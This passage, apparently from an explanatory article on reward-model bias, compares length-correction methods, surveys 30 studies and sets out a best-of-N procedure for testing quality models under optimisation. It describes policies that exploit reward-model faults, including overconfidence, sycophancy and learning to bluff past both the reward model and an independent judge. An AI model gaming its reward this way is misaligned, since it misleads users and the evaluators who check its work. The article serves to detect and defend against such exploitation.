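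| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation before | After curve method | After projection | Win rate, curve method | Win rate, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
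| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The win rates compare the answers chosen with the corrected score to those chosen with the original score, after a statistical adjustment for length.

Pooling gives the wrong length correction because prompts differ in the typical length and score of their answers. Suppose answers to one prompt are about 100 words long and score 1, and answers to another are about 300 words long and score 3, but length makes no difference among answers to the same prompt. The pooled trend is about 1 point per 100 words. Subtracting it penalises longer answers to each prompt by about that much, even though there was no length bias within either prompt.

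On school maths problems, the curve method left all five models with a positive within-prompt correlation. The AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while the accuracy of the other four changed by at most 0.6 points.

Projection did better overall, but its win rate on AllenAI's model was the worst in the table. Three of the researchers, Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer, had helped develop the projection method, and the team ran the rival method at only one untuned setting. The comparison is therefore better evidence that pooled correlations mislead than that projection beats the rival method. The team also did not measure confidence or sycophancy in the chosen answers, so they could not tell whether substitution or overcorrection made some cases worse.

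### What 30 published works reported

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the fall was found in the new best-of-64 tests. Another twelve reported that answers from an optimised policy were better, but did not report what happened to a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen did not measure how quality changed after optimisation. None measured confidence in the optimised policy's answers.

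By the survey's standard, there is no evidence that any of the 30 removed a bias without moving the problem elsewhere. However, missing measurements do not show that the methods failed, and some of the twelve may well have fully succeeded.

### A procedure for testing under optimisation

The procedure below turns the advice in *Reward Bias Substitution* into a test of any quality model. Steps 1 to 5 test the model itself, and step 6 applies when a developer has tried to correct a bias.

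1. **Choose the measures first.** Record length, stated confidence and sycophancy at least, and add any other feature that earlier tests flagged. Measuring sycophancy requires some prompts in which the user states a wrong belief. Choose a measure of correctness that does not depend on the quality model, such as an answer key, unit tests or experts who look up the facts.

2. **Use at least two starting policies.** Take them from different model families, since the same quality model can help one policy and harm another. Include the policy that the developer plans to deploy, and report the results separately.

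3. **Run best-of-N at several sizes.** Have each policy write 64 answers to each of 500 prompts, and compare the top choices for N = 1, 4, 16 and 64. The results at N = 1 are the baseline. The same 64 answers can serve every size. If they are sorted from the lowest score to the highest, the answer in position i is the best in a share C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(64, N) of all possible groups of N, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For N = 16, the top answer gets 25% of the weight and the second gets 19%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* averages over subsets in this way, using 8,192 answers per prompt.

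4. **Train a policy if the product will use training.** Run a short training from each starting policy with several seeds, and save the policy at regular intervals. Apply the same measures to every saved version.

5. **Plot the score and correctness together.** If the score keeps rising while correctness levels off or falls, the quality model is no longer a safe guide beyond that point. A change in confidence or length at the same point suggests what the policy is exploiting, and stress pairs built from those answers can test the suspicion.

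6. **Test corrections at several strengths.** Repeat the runs with the original score and with a quarter, half and all of the correction. If a partial correction improves quality and the full one harms it, the correction was too strong. If every strength harms quality, the feature probably carried real information. Report the standard deviation of the scores before and after, so that readers can spot a change of scale.

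### Cost and remaining gaps

Testing two policies on 500 prompts, with 64 answers per prompt from each policy, requires generating and scoring 64,000 answers, which is feasible with small policies. Checking correctness takes much more effort if people do it. A tester can reduce this work by drawing one group of each size per prompt and checking only each group's winner. That leaves at most 4,000 answers, or about 130 hours of work at two minutes each. Training is more demanding still. Testing three penalty strengths with four seeds each took twelve runs for a single starting policy, and the results were still imprecise.

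Best-of-64 is a fairly weak test. If one answer in 10,000 exploits a fault in the quality model, such an answer will appear among the 64 for only about 0.6% of prompts. A policy that finds the same fault in training can exploit it in every answer. Passing best-of-64 is therefore good evidence that the quality model will work in a product that picks from 64 drafts, but weaker evidence that it will work in one that trains on the scores.

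The larger gap is that testers can track only the features they have listed. Lamparth and colleagues accept that a clean result means only "no substitution within the measured panel". Their measures are also averages, which would miss a policy that became more confident on half the prompts and less confident on the other half. Reading the answers whose scores rose most can reveal exploits that nobody listed. A language model can help by suggesting how the answers from before and after optimisation differ.

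The measure of correctness may also rely on the same proxy as the quality model. If the quality model and the independent judge both favour a confident tone, a policy that learns to bluff will seem to improve on both. Using a judge from another company does not solve this when both models learned from similar human preferences. In the length-penalty experiment, a language model only had to decide whether an answer matched a known one, so tone could matter much less. Open-ended advice has no known answer to match, so the tester should first check the judge on confidently wrong answers from the optimised policy that experts have labelled.
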